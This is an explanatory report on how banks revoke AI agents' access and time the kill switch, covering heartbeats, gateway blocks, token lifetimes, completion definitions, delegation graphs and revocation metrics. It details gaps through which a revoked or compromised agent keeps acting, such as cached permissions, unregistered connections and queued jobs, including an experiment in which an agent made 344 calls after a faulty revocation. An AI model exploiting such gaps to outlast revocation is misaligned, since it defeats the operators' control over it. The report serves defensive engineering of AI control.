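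In a simulation in which 10 percent of heartbeats were lost, the receiving systems refused 0.15 percent of legitimate requests with a 30-second grace period and 1.11 percent with a 10-second one. A shorter grace period stops a bad agent sooner but interrupts legitimate ones more often. If the network fails completely, the sub-agents lose access within the same time limit as after a revocation. The heartbeats and checks don't need the issuer to be running.

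The heartbeat method depends on accurate clocks. If the receiving system's clock is 30 seconds slow, a revoked agent can keep its access for 70 seconds. A fast clock causes false refusals. An attacker who steals the key that signs the heartbeats can produce new ones, and the bank then has to tell every receiving system to reject that key. Deochake therefore keeps the key in secure hardware.

To fit the design into OAuth, Deochake suggests long-lived tokens, for example 24 hours, because the heartbeat now controls when access actually ends. A receiving system that checks the token but not the heartbeat would then accept a revoked agent for up to a day. The published procedure also checks only the direct parent's heartbeat. If a coordinator in the middle lost its own access but kept sending heartbeats, the agents below it would apparently keep theirs. In a test with 49 agents on four levels,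 every agent below the root lost access within 16 seconds, but before adopting the design, a bank should repeat that test with a coordinator that keeps sending heartbeats after losing access.

### Blocking at the gateway or cutting the network

An operator can also block the agent at the gateway, without going through the issuer. The gateway adds the agent's identity to a list, checks each call against it, and refuses the agent's calls even if its token is valid. The delay is the time the list takes to reach every gateway, plus any delay from caching.

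*Optional Traps* (2026) tested an automatic version on one small Google Cloud machine. An attacking program with a valid token logged in to a decoy service, which raised an alert that put the attacker on the gateway's list. The gateway refused the valid token at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, and it also refused the attacker under a forged identity. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. The 303 milliseconds include detection, which the time to revoke leaves out. Because the test used one gateway on one machine, it does not show how long a list takes to reach gateways in several regions.

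Blocking at the gateway works even when the issuer is down. If the gateway itself is down, the agent's calls fail too, unless they can bypass it. If only the control connection is down, the gateway cannot get the new list and keeps using the old one.

Network isolation blocks traffic that bypasses a gateway. The operator changes the firewall rules so that the agent's machine can't reach anything, and closes connections that are already open, since some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. This doesn't depend on the issuer, but it requires a working connection to the firewall or the host. It doesn't stop an attacker who is using a copy of the token on another machine.

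*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when the agent tries to leave its boundary. The quarantine is an automatic reaction to one kind of behaviour, so a payment agent that sends false payments through its normal gateway might never trigger it. The same work describes an NVIDIA runtime that combines isolation with revocation by issuing new credentials and invalidating the old ones when an operator restarts an agent's sandbox.

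### Replacing a static key

Older systems may accept only a static key, a secret that works until someone disables it. In a normal replacement, staff create a new key, install it in every program that uses the old one, check that those programs work and then disable the old key. The agent keeps its access until that last step, so in an emergency the bank may have to disable the old key first and accept that the other programs will fail until they have the new key.

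*Federating Trust Perimeters* proposes separate measurements for replacing a key and removing a member. Those for key replacement include how long a firm's own programs and its partners' programs take to pick up the new key. For removal, the measurement is how long the member's programs can still reach anyone. A kill-switch test needs this second kind of measurement, because a dashboard that reports a finished key replacement may show only that the new key works.

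Okta lets an administrator deactivate an agent's public key only if the agent has at least two, so if it has only one, the administrator must first add a second. If the system that stores or distributes keys is down, the old key keeps working because it doesn't expire.

### The slowest path sets the total

The limits below apply to the invented agent, which sends one payment every 30 seconds. They are measured from when the order takes effect at the issuer or control system.

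| Method and invented setting | Longest delay | Most payments in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token that gateways check only locally, revoked or not | 60 minutes | 120 |
| 5-minute token that gateways check only locally, revoked or not | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Check with the issuer, with answers cached for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Gateway that fetches revocations every 5 seconds | About 5 seconds | 1 |
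| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, with a grace period of 30 | 40 seconds | 2 |
| Pushed event that never arrives, with a 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 120 |
| Static key | No limit until someone disables it | No limit |

A real agent uses several access paths at once. Suppose the bank decides at 14:00 to revoke the agent, and an administrator finishes disabling its record and revoking its tokens at 14:03. The bank has already taken the agent's entries off the nightly payment list, and four paths remain.

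| Path | What decides the end | Latest possible acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent that looks up payees | Heartbeats stop at 14:03 | 14:03:40 |
| Payment gateway | 5-minute cache | 14:08 |
| Older ledger system | Staff disable its static key | 14:20 |
| Customer-records gateway | Local check of a 60-minute token issued at 13:35 | 14:35 |

The bank can be sure only after 35 minutes that the agent has no access left. If the agent's last change to a customer record is made at 14:33, the time to revoke is 33 minutes. The average of the four limits is less than 17 minutes, but it is a poor guide to when the agent has lost all access. Up to 16 payments worth 64,000 euros can leave by 14:08, so reducing the payment gateway's cache to five seconds would save the bank money, but it would not shorten the total time.

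Blocking the agent's identity at the records gateway at 14:04 would cut the limit to 20 minutes, because the ledger system would then be the slowest path. Access on each path ends when the fastest working method takes effect, and the total time is the longest of these times across all paths. Adding a second fast method to an already fast path therefore achieves little.

More paths also make a long wait more likely. If an agent holds several 60-minute tokens that it obtained at unrelated times, the average wait for the last one to expire is 60 × n / (n + 1) minutes, where n is the number of tokens. The wait averages 30 minutes for one token, 45 for three and 54 for nine.

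### Credentials that several users share

All these methods work on a credential or an identity, so they cannot separate users who share one. If the payment agent and two other agents use the same key, the ledger system treats them as one user, and the bank can only stop all three or none. Similarly, the bank cannot block an agent that uses an employee's login without also blocking the employee. Such a stop disrupts more work, so I expect operators to take longer to decide to use it.

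Agents can also share infrastructure in ways that are easy to miss. Okta's three-step procedure includes disabling the associated authorization server, and Releasebot's list for October 2026 includes a feature that lets firms put several tool servers behind a single authorization server. If healthy agents get their tokens from the same server, disabling it would presumably cut them off too. Similarly, if a gateway exchanges every agent's token for one key to an older system, all the agents appear in that system as the same user. The bank then has to block the agent at the gateway, where it can still be identified.

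The remedy is to give each agent and sub-agent its own identity. In *Optional Traps*, the legitimate program could keep working because the gateway identified it as a different client. *Agent Authenticator* goes further and creates a separate key pair for each service, so a bank could withdraw an agent's payment key and leave its read-only key. Each request also carries a counter that must increase. If it doesn't, the service treats the key as copied and revokes it, so this check would also detect two agents sharing a key.

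Separate identities don't solve every case. South points out that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a team whose members have different permissions. If one member's account is compromised, the bank may want to withdraw only that person's instructions, but revoking the agent's credential would stop its work for everyone.

### How short a token's lifetime should be

A shorter token lifetime limits the damage from any revocation that fails to reach a gateway, but it gives the issuer more work. A thousand agents with 60-minute tokens need 1,000 renewals an hour, and with 5-minute tokens they need 12,000, or about three a second. Checking every call with the issuer creates much more load, at 600,000 checks an hour if each agent makes ten calls a minute.

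Most issuers could probably handle the renewals, so dependence on the issuer is the greater concern. Suppose the issuer is down for ten minutes and agents renew their tokens only on expiry. If the tokens were issued at evenly spread times, one agent in six would lose access during the outage with 60-minute tokens, and every agent would with 5-minute tokens. Renewing a 60-minute token after 45 minutes would protect every agent from a 15-minute outage, but the average wait after a revocation would be longer.

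South notes that a long task may outlive its first access token, so the agent needs a safe way to get another. The refresh token that makes this possible usually lasts longer than the access token, so a bank gains very little from shortening the lifetime of access tokens if it forgets to revoke the refresh token.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* shows how much delay the shortest credential lifetimes might add. Its broker creates a credential at the time of execution, which took 12 milliseconds for one kind of workload and 47 milliseconds for another. All the broker's checks together took 28 milliseconds and 137 milliseconds, respectively. These delays would hardly affect an agent that makes one payment every 30 seconds, but each payment would depend on the broker being up.

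A bank can set different token lifetimes for different agents. The payment agent can do damage quickly, and clerks can take over its work during an outage, so a 5-minute token or a check at every call seems worth the extra dependence. An agent that only reads public exchange rates could keep a 60-minute token. For agents between these two, the bank first has to decide how long it could tolerate a revoked agent still having access.

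## When a revocation is complete

A revocation passes through several systems on its way to the gateways, and most of them can report success before the agent has lost its access. A dashboard that shows "revoked" may be showing the issuer's record, proof that a message arrived, or confirmation from the gateways. In autumn 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a definition of completion based on what happens at the gateways. Zhu and Wang proposed a stricter definition that also covers work the agent has left in other systems.

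### Six stages

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, numbered C0 to C5.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer commit | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other system has received it |
| C1, queueing | The sending system has saved a signed message about it | The message may not arrive |
| C2, transport acknowledgement | The receiver has confirmed that the message arrived | The receiver may fail to store it |
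| C3, storage | The receiver has checked the signature and saved the message | The receiver may fail to pass it on |
| C4, enforcement | Every gateway has saved the order to refuse the agent and returned a receipt | A call that a gateway allowed earlier may still take effect |
| C5, effect prevention | No effect has come through any of the gateways during a stated period | An effect may occur after the period ends |

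The definition of completion uses only three of the stages:

complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

Here, e is a delegation, which allows one agent to use one tool within set limits, and W is the observation period. The formula omits C1 to C3 because they only track the progress of a message.

Evidence for C5 has to come from the place where the effect would occur. For a payment, that means the payment system's own records, because a gateway's log shows only the gateway's decision. The bank also has to fix the list of gateways, the calls it will check and the length of the period in advance, and the verdict applies only to those gateways, calls and that period.

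### Why a stored message is not enough

An issuer can report C0, a sending system can report C1 and C2, and a receiver can report C3. Liu and colleagues prove that no rule can reliably recognise a complete revocation if its evidence ends at C3. This makes the evidence harder to collect, because a bank may have only two or three receivers but dozens of gateways.

The proof compares two executions. In the healthy one, the issuer records the revocation, the receiver stores the message, and every gateway starts refusing the agent, so all its later calls fail. In the faulty one, the receiver gets the same message by the same route and stores it, but its connection to one gateway then fails. That gateway still has the agent's old permission in its cache, so one call takes effect.

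The evidence up to C3 is identical in both executions, so any rule based on it must give the same answer for both. A rule that answers "complete" is wrong about the faulty execution, and one that answers "not complete" cannot confirm the revocation that worked.

A bank can avoid this problem by collecting evidence of C4 and C5. It can also do without receipts if every gateway is certain to reject expired tokens, but then it has to wait for the agent's last token to expire.

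### A receiver that could not pass the order on

Liu and colleagues then created the faulty execution on 16 cloud servers, eight of which were gateways. Keycloak, the identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, A and B, and each receiver forwarded it to four gateways. The researchers could count effects at two services behind the gateways. One created a file for each successful call, and the other added a database row.

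In each of the test's 30 paired blocks, the researchers revoked access once with normal delivery and once with a fault, alternating the order between blocks, and then repaired the fault. In each phase they sent the same 225 calls through the gateways. The fault was a firewall rule that blocked only receiver B's connection to the gateways' control addresses. B could still receive messages from Keycloak, and the gateways could still handle calls, so a general outage could not explain the results.

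With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls in every block. With the fault, receiver B returned a success code and stored the message every time. However, its four gateways allowed all 112 of their calls, and each of those calls took effect. Once the researchers removed the firewall rule, the order reached the gateways and they refused all calls again. A second set of 16 servers gave identical results in another 30 blocks.

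The test layout fixed the failure rate of 49.78 percent (112 of 225) in advance, because receiver B served half the gateways and the researchers had spread the calls evenly across the gateways. If B had served only one gateway, 28 calls would have gone through, or about 12 percent. For the same reason, the 60 blocks are not independent observations and cannot be used to estimate how often a receiver fails like this at a real firm. They do show that the failure can occur while every report up to C3 looks normal.

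The researchers wrote the receivers and gateways themselves. A commercial receiver might wait for its gateways to reply before confirming, which would close the gap. But the failure does not depend on their gateway code. They repeated the test on one machine with two copies of Open Policy Agent, an independently maintained program for access decisions, and cut one copy off from updates. Again, 112 of 225 calls took effect.

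Keycloak had correctly recorded the message as delivered, so it would not have sent it again to repair the fault. The researchers suggest three other ways to get the order to the gateways: start a repair when gateway receipts are missing, keep a separate record of revocations that can be read independently, or treat the message as pending until the gateways have enforced it.

### An agent that chose its own calls

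An agent may respond to a refusal by retrying, switching tools or giving up, which a test with prepared calls can't show. Liu and colleagues therefore took an agent and ten file and database tasks from MCPMark, a public benchmark. They ran each task twice under each condition with GPT-4.1 mini, revoking the agent's access after its first tool call and letting it continue.

With normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls over the 20 runs. The gateways refused them all, so none had any effect. When the revocation order got no further than C3, the agent made 344 further calls. All of them went through, and they produced 145 effects.

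These figures do not show what failure rate a bank could expect. The refusals changed the agent's behaviour. Excluding runs in which it stopped at once, it made about 2 further calls per run when the gateways refused it and about 19 when they didn't. The agent was also bad at its work, and only 4 of the study's 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, passed the benchmark's check.

In 4 of the 20 runs with the faulty revocation, no effect occurred. The agent made no further calls in two of them, and its calls changed nothing in the other two. A tester who checked only for effects would have passed all four runs, even though the agent still had access. This is a good reason to require C4 as well as C5.

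Gateway receipts alone are not enough either. The researchers applied three rules to eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave the wrong answer in the other seven, and treating C4 as completion did so in five. In three of those five, all the gateways had sent receipts but the records also showed a violation. In the other two, evidence about effects was missing or the observation period was still running. The full rule was correct in all eight cases, but the researchers had written the cases to test it.

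Their monitoring program also keeps a violation on record even if the missing receipt arrives later. A late receipt shows that the gateway now refuses the agent, but it doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made.

### Calls that have already passed the check

Even if a gateway enforces a revocation correctly, a call it allowed a moment earlier may still take effect afterwards. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, showed this in Kafka, software that stores streams of records on servers called brokers. He paused a write request after a broker had approved it, deleted the permission behind it and waited until every broker had applied the deletion. When he let the request continue, it still added its record. He also found that NATS, a messaging system, can report no stored or pending messages while work it has already handed out can still publish results.

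Santos-Grueiro separates three conditions that are easy to confuse:

- Future-use closure: no new request can obtain the revoked authority.
- Effect closure: nothing already approved can still cause an effect that the firm would reject.
- Quiescence: all the work has stopped.

A bank needs future-use closure and effect closure, but it can let harmless work finish. Santos-Grueiro built a gate for Kafka that blocks new use of the revoked authority and delays confirmation of the revocation until earlier requests have finished. In his test deployment, the gate closed the write path he studied without blocking unrelated requests. The operator waits longer for confirmation but can rely on it for that path.

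### Closing everything that rests on one grant

Zhu and Wang define a complete revocation by reference to the grant of authority, which they call a root. For the invented payment agent, the root would be the bank's decision to let it repair failed payments. Credentials, delegated tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and half-finished operations may all depend on that decision. The revocation is complete when nothing that depends on it can cause another effect under the old grant and the bank has a record of any late effects that got through. Zhu and Wang call this state root-scoped quiescence. Work with separate authorization may continue.

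Their counterexample involves a worker program that serves two roots, A and B. Work under A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider, such as a hold on funds. The operator then receives confirmation that A's task is cancelled, revokes its token and sees that its process has ended. All three observations are accurate, but the worker can still pick up the message already in the queue and turn the reservation into a payment.

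Shutting down the worker would prevent the payment, but it would also stop B's legitimate work. Leaving the worker running could let A's payment go out under B's permission. Zhu and Wang would keep the worker running and refuse any action that depends on A. Work that began under A may continue only if a fresh authorization decision finds B sufficient. The system then replaces A with B in a single step and leaves the operation unchanged. If the work needed both A and B from the start, B alone is not sufficient and the work has to end.

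Their protocol has five main steps:

1. The issuer records the end of the old grant. Nobody can then use it to create credentials or pass on authority.
2. Every system where an effect could occur starts refusing the old grant. They call this refusal a fence.
3. Each system accounts for the work it holds under the old grant. It must close the work, move it to separate authority, or show that it took effect before the fence.
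4. A coordinating program matches every message that one system sent to another with a record of how it ended.
5. A separate verifier checks the evidence and gives a verdict.

Work can still get through between the first two steps. The protocol allows this but requires a receipt for each effect. If the invented bank's payment system put up its fence five minutes after the issuer acted, up to ten payments could go out in between, and each would need a receipt.

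Matching messages catches work that separate checks would miss. Suppose one check finds that the scheduler has no work. The scheduler then collects 30 entries from the payment list, and a second check finds the list empty. Both results were accurate at the time, but the 30 payments are still in progress.

The verifier gives one of three verdicts:

- Complete: all the required evidence is present and nothing remains open.
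- Not complete: the evidence identifies something that is still open or that got through without a proper record.
- Undetermined: the evidence shows no such problem but is missing, out of date or contradictory.

If a revocation has both a known problem and missing evidence, the verdict is "not complete", so the operator can start work on the known problem. Waiting never changes either negative verdict to "complete".

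Zhu and Wang tried the rules in 17 small cases, using harmless records instead of payments. One was the late scheduled action described earlier, which failed only when the receiving system refused the old authority. All 17 ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. Of the 11 that produced a verdict, six were complete, three not complete and two undetermined. In one of the complete cases, two effects got through before the fence, and the verdict came only after the program had a receipt for each. In another, the work moved from root A to root B and continued.

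They wrote a second program to check the records, and it agreed in all 17 cases. They then altered the records in 44 ways, recalculating the digital fingerprints to match, and the checker rejected all 44. These results are good evidence that the programs follow the rules, but weaker evidence that the method would work in a bank, because the same two people designed the rules, the cases and both programs, and no outside provider took part. Their proof that a "complete" verdict is never wrong also depends on nine assumptions, including that the inventory of the systems involved is complete.

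### Agents with several sources of authority

It is harder to decide who should lose authority when an agent has received it from several others. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw delegations as a network, with an arrow from each agent to the agents it authorises. When a firm withdraws one delegation, an agent should lose its authority only if every route from a trusted source to that agent used the withdrawn arrow:

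revoked agents = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents that have at least one route from a trusted source in the network G.

Suppose the invented bank's payee-lookup sub-agent also works for an agent in the fraud team. If the bank withdraws the payment agent's delegation to it, the sub-agent still has authority from the fraud agent. A rule that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would interrupt the fraud team's work. A revocation can also cover too little. If the sub-agent has passed a task to an agent at another firm, revoking only the bank's own agents would leave the outside agent active.

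When a bank withdraws several delegations at once, it should calculate their combined effect. If it assesses the withdrawal of each of the sub-agent's two delegations separately, it finds each time that the other still stands, so it revokes no agent, even though the sub-agent has lost both. In simulated networks, adding up separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases. A bank could easily make this mistake during an incident, when several teams are withdrawing access at the same time.

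The VERA researchers also ran 25 workflow variants 20 times each in LangGraph. Thirteen of the variants contained an agent with several sources of authority. In all 320 tests that withdrew one of those sources, revoking the whole branch wrongly cut off the shared agent. The researchers' own rule never did, but that means little because the rule defines the right answer. The simpler methods' failures are more informative. Revocation limited to one organisation missed an agent in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another.

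To apply such a rule, a bank has to keep a history of delegations. *ResidualAuth* (2026) shows that two histories can lead to the same current permissions but require opposite decisions after the same revocation. For example, the payee-lookup sub-agent might have received its permission from the payment agent alone, or from both the payment agent and the fraud agent. A list of current permissions could look the same in both cases, but if the bank revokes the payment agent's permission, the sub-agent should lose its own only in the first case.

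*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a simpler design, which revokes a permission together with every permission derived from it. This also stops a queued worker that starts running after someone has cancelled the main task.

The broader cut may be safer at first if an attacker has taken over an agent. VERA's rule depends only on authority, so the shared sub-agent would stay active even if the attacker had fed it false payee details through the payment agent. The bank could suspend the sub-agent, check it and then restore the fraud team's access. For a routine change, such as the end of a project, the selective rule seems better because nobody has reason to distrust the shared sub-agent.

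VERA also assumes that any one source of authority is sufficient, so its rules do not cover a payment that needs approval from two departments and should stop when either withdraws it. Zhu and Wang's rules cover this case. VERA only works out who should lose authority, so the bank still has to confirm that the gateways enforce the result.

### The payment agent's sub-agent and nightly job

In the invented incident, the compromised payment agent has put 30 false payments on the nightly list by 18:00. Suppose this time the operator revokes its access at 18:00 and every gateway confirms by 18:05. No payment from the agent leaves during the bank's one-hour observation period, so the revocation is complete shortly after 19:00 by the six-stage definition. At 02:00 the scheduler still sends the false payments, because it uses its own credential.

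A longer observation period, ending at 03:00, would have detected the payments if the bank could link them to the agent that listed them. But the money would already have left, and the operator would have had no warning at 18:05 that 30 payments were waiting.

By Zhu and Wang's definition, each entry on the list is unfinished work under the agent's grant, so the revocation is not complete at 18:05. The operator then has almost eight hours to delete the false entries. A genuine entry can stay if it gets separate authorization, for instance from a clerk who may approve such payments, but the payment must remain exactly as it was. If the clerk corrects the account number, it becomes a different payment and needs a new approval.

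The sub-agent has its own credential and therefore its own delegation. In the six-stage scheme, proof that the payment agent has lost its access does not show whether the sub-agent has lost its own, so the bank has to check the two separately. For Zhu and Wang, the sub-agent's credential rests on the same root, so the verdict cannot be "complete" until the bank has closed that credential or, if the fraud team also uses the sub-agent, moved the sub-agent's remaining work to the fraud team's grant.

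The table compares the two definitions shortly after 19:00. All the situations are invented, and everything they don't mention is in order.

| Situation | Six stages, one-hour period | Zhu and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| One gateway has sent no confirmation | Not complete | Undetermined |
| 30 false payments remain on the list | Complete | Not complete |
| The list does not record who added each entry | Complete | Undetermined |
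| The operator has deleted the 30 false payments | Complete | Complete |
| The false payments are on a list missing from the bank's inventory | Complete | Complete, but wrong |

The six stages are easier to adopt because a bank needs only receipts from its gateways and a check of its payment records. Under the stricter definition, every queue and scheduler must record whose authority each item depends on, and few older systems are likely to do that. A practical compromise would be to use the six stages for access and search the known queues and schedules by hand. That search would have caught the 30 payments if someone had known to check the nightly list.

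### What neither definition covers

Both definitions depend on the bank's own list of systems. If a developer once connected the agent directly to the older ledger system and nobody registered the connection, the agent can keep changing the ledger after the revocation is judged complete. Collecting more evidence from the registered gateways will not reveal that connection.

Under either definition, a revocation can be complete without recovering money already paid or information already copied. Zhu and Wang record payments that went through before the fence, but they treat recovery as a separate process with its own authorization. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a cached result can remain after the agent loses access to its source. If the agent has copied customer records to another system, the copies stay there after the revocation.

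The agent may also bind the bank after losing its technical access. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but under common law a third party may still rely on its apparent authority if the bank had presented the agent as authorised and the third party deals with it in good faith, without notice of the revocation. Suppose the agent can still send messages and agrees new payment terms with a supplier at 18:30. The bank may have to honour those terms even though every gateway has refused the agent since 18:05. The bank should therefore also notify the firms the agent deals with.

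Some outside providers supply no usable evidence. Zhu and Wang show that analysis cannot solve this, using an argument similar to the one about C3. They compare a case where the provider has no work left from the agent with one where it holds a delayed job that will make a payment tomorrow. If the provider offers no way to list or block such jobs, the bank has the same evidence in both cases, and "undetermined" is the only sound verdict. Cutting the connection would not stop a job that the provider already holds. Before an incident, the bank has to choose providers that can list the agent's outstanding jobs and refuse to carry them out once the bank has revoked the agent's authority.

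## Measuring and setting the time to revoke

A bank needs to know what counts as a complete revocation before it can time one. The time to revoke runs from the decision to the last effect, but vendors, draft specifications and dashboards often use different start or end points. Those differences can change the measured time more than faster technology would.

### One incident, four results

Suppose an attacker takes over a payment agent, which sends its first false payment at 0:00. An alert reaches an operator six minutes later, at 6:00, and the operator decides at 10:00 to revoke the agent. The issuer disables it at 10:20, and all the gateways are refusing it by 10:50. But one payment service checks tokens locally, so it keeps accepting the agent's payments until the agent's token expires at 19:00.

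| Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, 10:00 | Issuer disables the agent, 10:20 | 20 seconds |
| Decision, 10:00 | Gateways refuse the agent, 10:50 | 50 seconds |
| Decision, 10:00 | Last false payment, 19:00 | 9 minutes |
| First false payment, 0:00 | Last false payment, 19:00 | 19 minutes |

All four results are accurate. If the agent sends 8,000 euros a minute throughout, it sends 152,000 euros in total, including 72,000 after the decision. It sends less than 3,000 euros during the 20 seconds that the issuer's dashboard would show.

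Published definitions differ on when to start and stop counting. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft specification for controlling agents' access, counts from the revocation command until no checkpoint in the deployment accepts the agent. If the operator gives the command at 10:00, the result is 50 seconds or 9 minutes, depending on whether the payment service counts as a checkpoint. The Hacker News' *Time-to-Revoke* (2026) starts when defenders discover that a credential is exposed, which would give 13 minutes. Borah's *Governing AI Agent Identities* (2026) counts from the compromise of a credential until it becomes useless, which would give at least 19 minutes. The company NuSummit includes "Mean Time to Revoke AI Agent Access" in its suggested measures and starts counting at "a trigger event", which could be the alert or the decision.

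Starting the clock at the compromise covers the whole exposure, but the bank may not know when the compromise happened. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) points out that an attacker with a stolen signing key can produce tokens and log entries that look exactly like genuine ones. Investigators then have to estimate when the compromise happened. The decision to revoke has an exact time, and starting the clock then measures the kill switch separately from the monitoring.

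Measuring from the decision can also make the time to revoke look shorter when the operator hesitates. In the example, the token expires at 19:00 whatever the operator does. The time to revoke would have been 13 minutes if the operator had decided at 6:00, but one minute if the operator had waited until 18:00. The bank would have lost 152,000 euros in both cases, because the agent could have sent all its payments through the one service that still accepted them.

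The bank should therefore record all six times and report the total exposure next to the time to revoke. The times should come from records that the agent cannot alter. According to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, banks are separating activity records from their agents more firmly to prevent tampering. The legal framework in *Law at the Speed of AI* also records separate times for the legal act that ends the agent's authority and for the technical stop, and measures the interval between them.

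### Why an average misleads

Suppose the bank runs ten drills. Nine take 20 seconds, and one takes 30 minutes because a service was checking tokens locally. The mean time to revoke is 3.3 minutes, so the bank meets a 5-minute target even though one drill took six times that long.

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3.3 minutes |
| Median | 20 seconds |
| 90th percentile | 20 seconds |
| 95th percentile | 30 minutes |
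| Maximum | 30 minutes |
| Share within 5 minutes | 90 percent |

The median shows the typical result, and the maximum shows the worst so far. Ten drills are too few for a high percentile to show how bad the slow cases are without depending on a single freak result. The 90th percentile is the ninth-fastest result, which leaves out the slow drill, and the 95th is the slowest result. The bank should choose the percentile before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that gives a pass.

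The ratio of the maximum to the mean can also indicate what caused the delay. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, where regular polling caused most of the delay, the maximum was twice the mean. In the ten invented drills, the maximum is about nine times the mean, which suggests that one access path failed to receive the order and that the others work well. Making the other nine drills faster would hardly change the mean.

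The mean is useful for estimating costs. Ten real revocations with these times would let out 264,000 euros after the decision, or 26,400 each on average. But a single incident would account for 240,000 euros of that, and a bank that can tolerate 100,000 euros per incident needs to know this.

The slow drill might also not have finished. Suppose the testers stopped after 30 minutes, while the service was still accepting the agent. If they drop the drill as incomplete, the mean falls to 20 seconds, and omitting the worst result makes the bank's record look better. If they enter 30 minutes, they understate a time that could be an hour or a day. With such a result, which statisticians call censored, the bank knows only that the mean is at least 3.3 minutes, but it can still report a median of 20 seconds, a maximum of more than 30 minutes, and nine out of ten drills within the target. It should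 count the unfinished drill, and any revocation it could not verify, as a failure.

Estimating the total by adding up figures for the separate stages is also risky. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Rethinking Authorization for the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) does this for a related measure, the time a system needs to understand an agent's plan. The article calls this measure a mean but sets its target at the 95th percentile, which it approximates by adding the 95th percentiles of four stages.

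The bank has to time the whole revocation, because the 95th percentiles of the stages do not generally add up to the 95th percentile of the total. Suppose a revocation has two independent stages, and each takes 5 seconds in 96 percent of cases and 10 minutes in the other 4 percent. The 95th percentile of each stage is 5 seconds, so the sum is 10 seconds. But at least one stage is slow in almost 8 percent of revocations, so the true 95th percentile is about 10 minutes.

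Mixing different agents in one average causes a similar problem. Borah warns against combining scores for agents and human users, since a mature programme for staff accounts can hide a poor one for agents. The same can happen among agents. If the nine quick drills involved agents that only read exchange rates and the slow one involved the payment agent, the bank can learn almost nothing from the average about the money at risk.

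### Deriving the objective from a tolerable loss

The revocation time objective should depend on how much the bank can afford to lose in one incident. The calculation is simple if the agent causes losses at a steady rate:

revocation time objective = tolerable loss / loss per minute − detection time − decision time

If false payments go out at 8,000 euros a minute, they reach a limit of 100,000 euros in 12.5 minutes. If detection and decision take 10 minutes, that leaves 2.5 minutes for the revocation. In the incident above, the gateways would have met this objective, but the payment service would have missed it by six and a half minutes.

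tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a post on a personal blog, uses the same multiplication to work out the minimum cost of an incident. It opens with an agent that kept running for 43 minutes after someone used the kill switch, but gives no source for the story. The post also claims that a feature that does its damage faster than the bank can contain it has no kill switch at all. This goes too far, because a switch that takes nine minutes still prevents the losses of the tenth.

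Its practical advice is better. Operators' instructions should state how long a stop normally takes and when to try a stronger method, for instance after 60 seconds if the expected time is 45. One team should also be responsible for the total time to revoke, because a platform team may extend a cache's lifetime to reduce load, or a deployment team may add a retry, without knowing that the change slows the kill switch.

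The result depends heavily on the loss rate the bank puts into the formula. The figure of 8,000 euros a minute assumes payments of average size, but an attacker would choose larger ones. If the bank's controls allow 2 payments a minute of up to 10,000 euros each, a compromised agent can send 20,000 euros a minute and use up the tolerance in 5 minutes. Detection and decision take 10 minutes, so even instant revocation would be too late. The bank should use the highest rate its controls permit, which may be far above the rate in its records.

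Lowering that rate can help more than speeding up the kill switch. If the bank halves the rate by limiting the agent to 4,000 euros a minute, 100,000 euros lasts 25 minutes. Detection and decision still take 10 minutes, so the objective for revocation rises from 2.5 minutes to 15.

If detection takes longer than the allowance, the bank needs a limit that applies before payments are sent. It could cap the total that the agent may release before a clerk checks its work. At the agent's normal pace, a cap of 100,000 euros on all payments would require a check every 12.5 minutes, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. A narrower cap might cover only payments to account numbers that the agent has changed. This would catch the most suspicious payments without interrupting most of the others, but the bank would need a separate limit for fraud that doesn't involve a changed account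 number.

The formula does not fit work that is waiting to run, such as the false payments on the nightly list, which cost nothing until the job starts. For these payments, the objective is a deadline of 02:00 for the bank to remove them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

An automated system at Knight Capital, a US securities broker, lost money much faster than the invented agent. It was a conventional order router with no AI. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

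In late July 2012, a technician at Knight failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. On 1 August, that server ran old, defective code that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of those minutes, although the loss came from the positions Knight was left with and did not build up evenly.

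The 45 minutes include the time Knight's staff spent working out what was wrong, so they don't measure the time to revoke alone. From about 8:01, well before trading opened at 9:30 and any loss occurred, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that referred to the router and an error. Nobody had designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them on arrival. Firms measuring detection time should not count a fault as detected if no one has read the alert.

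When trading opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the defective code as well. The SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

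The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales, so its positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. At that pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

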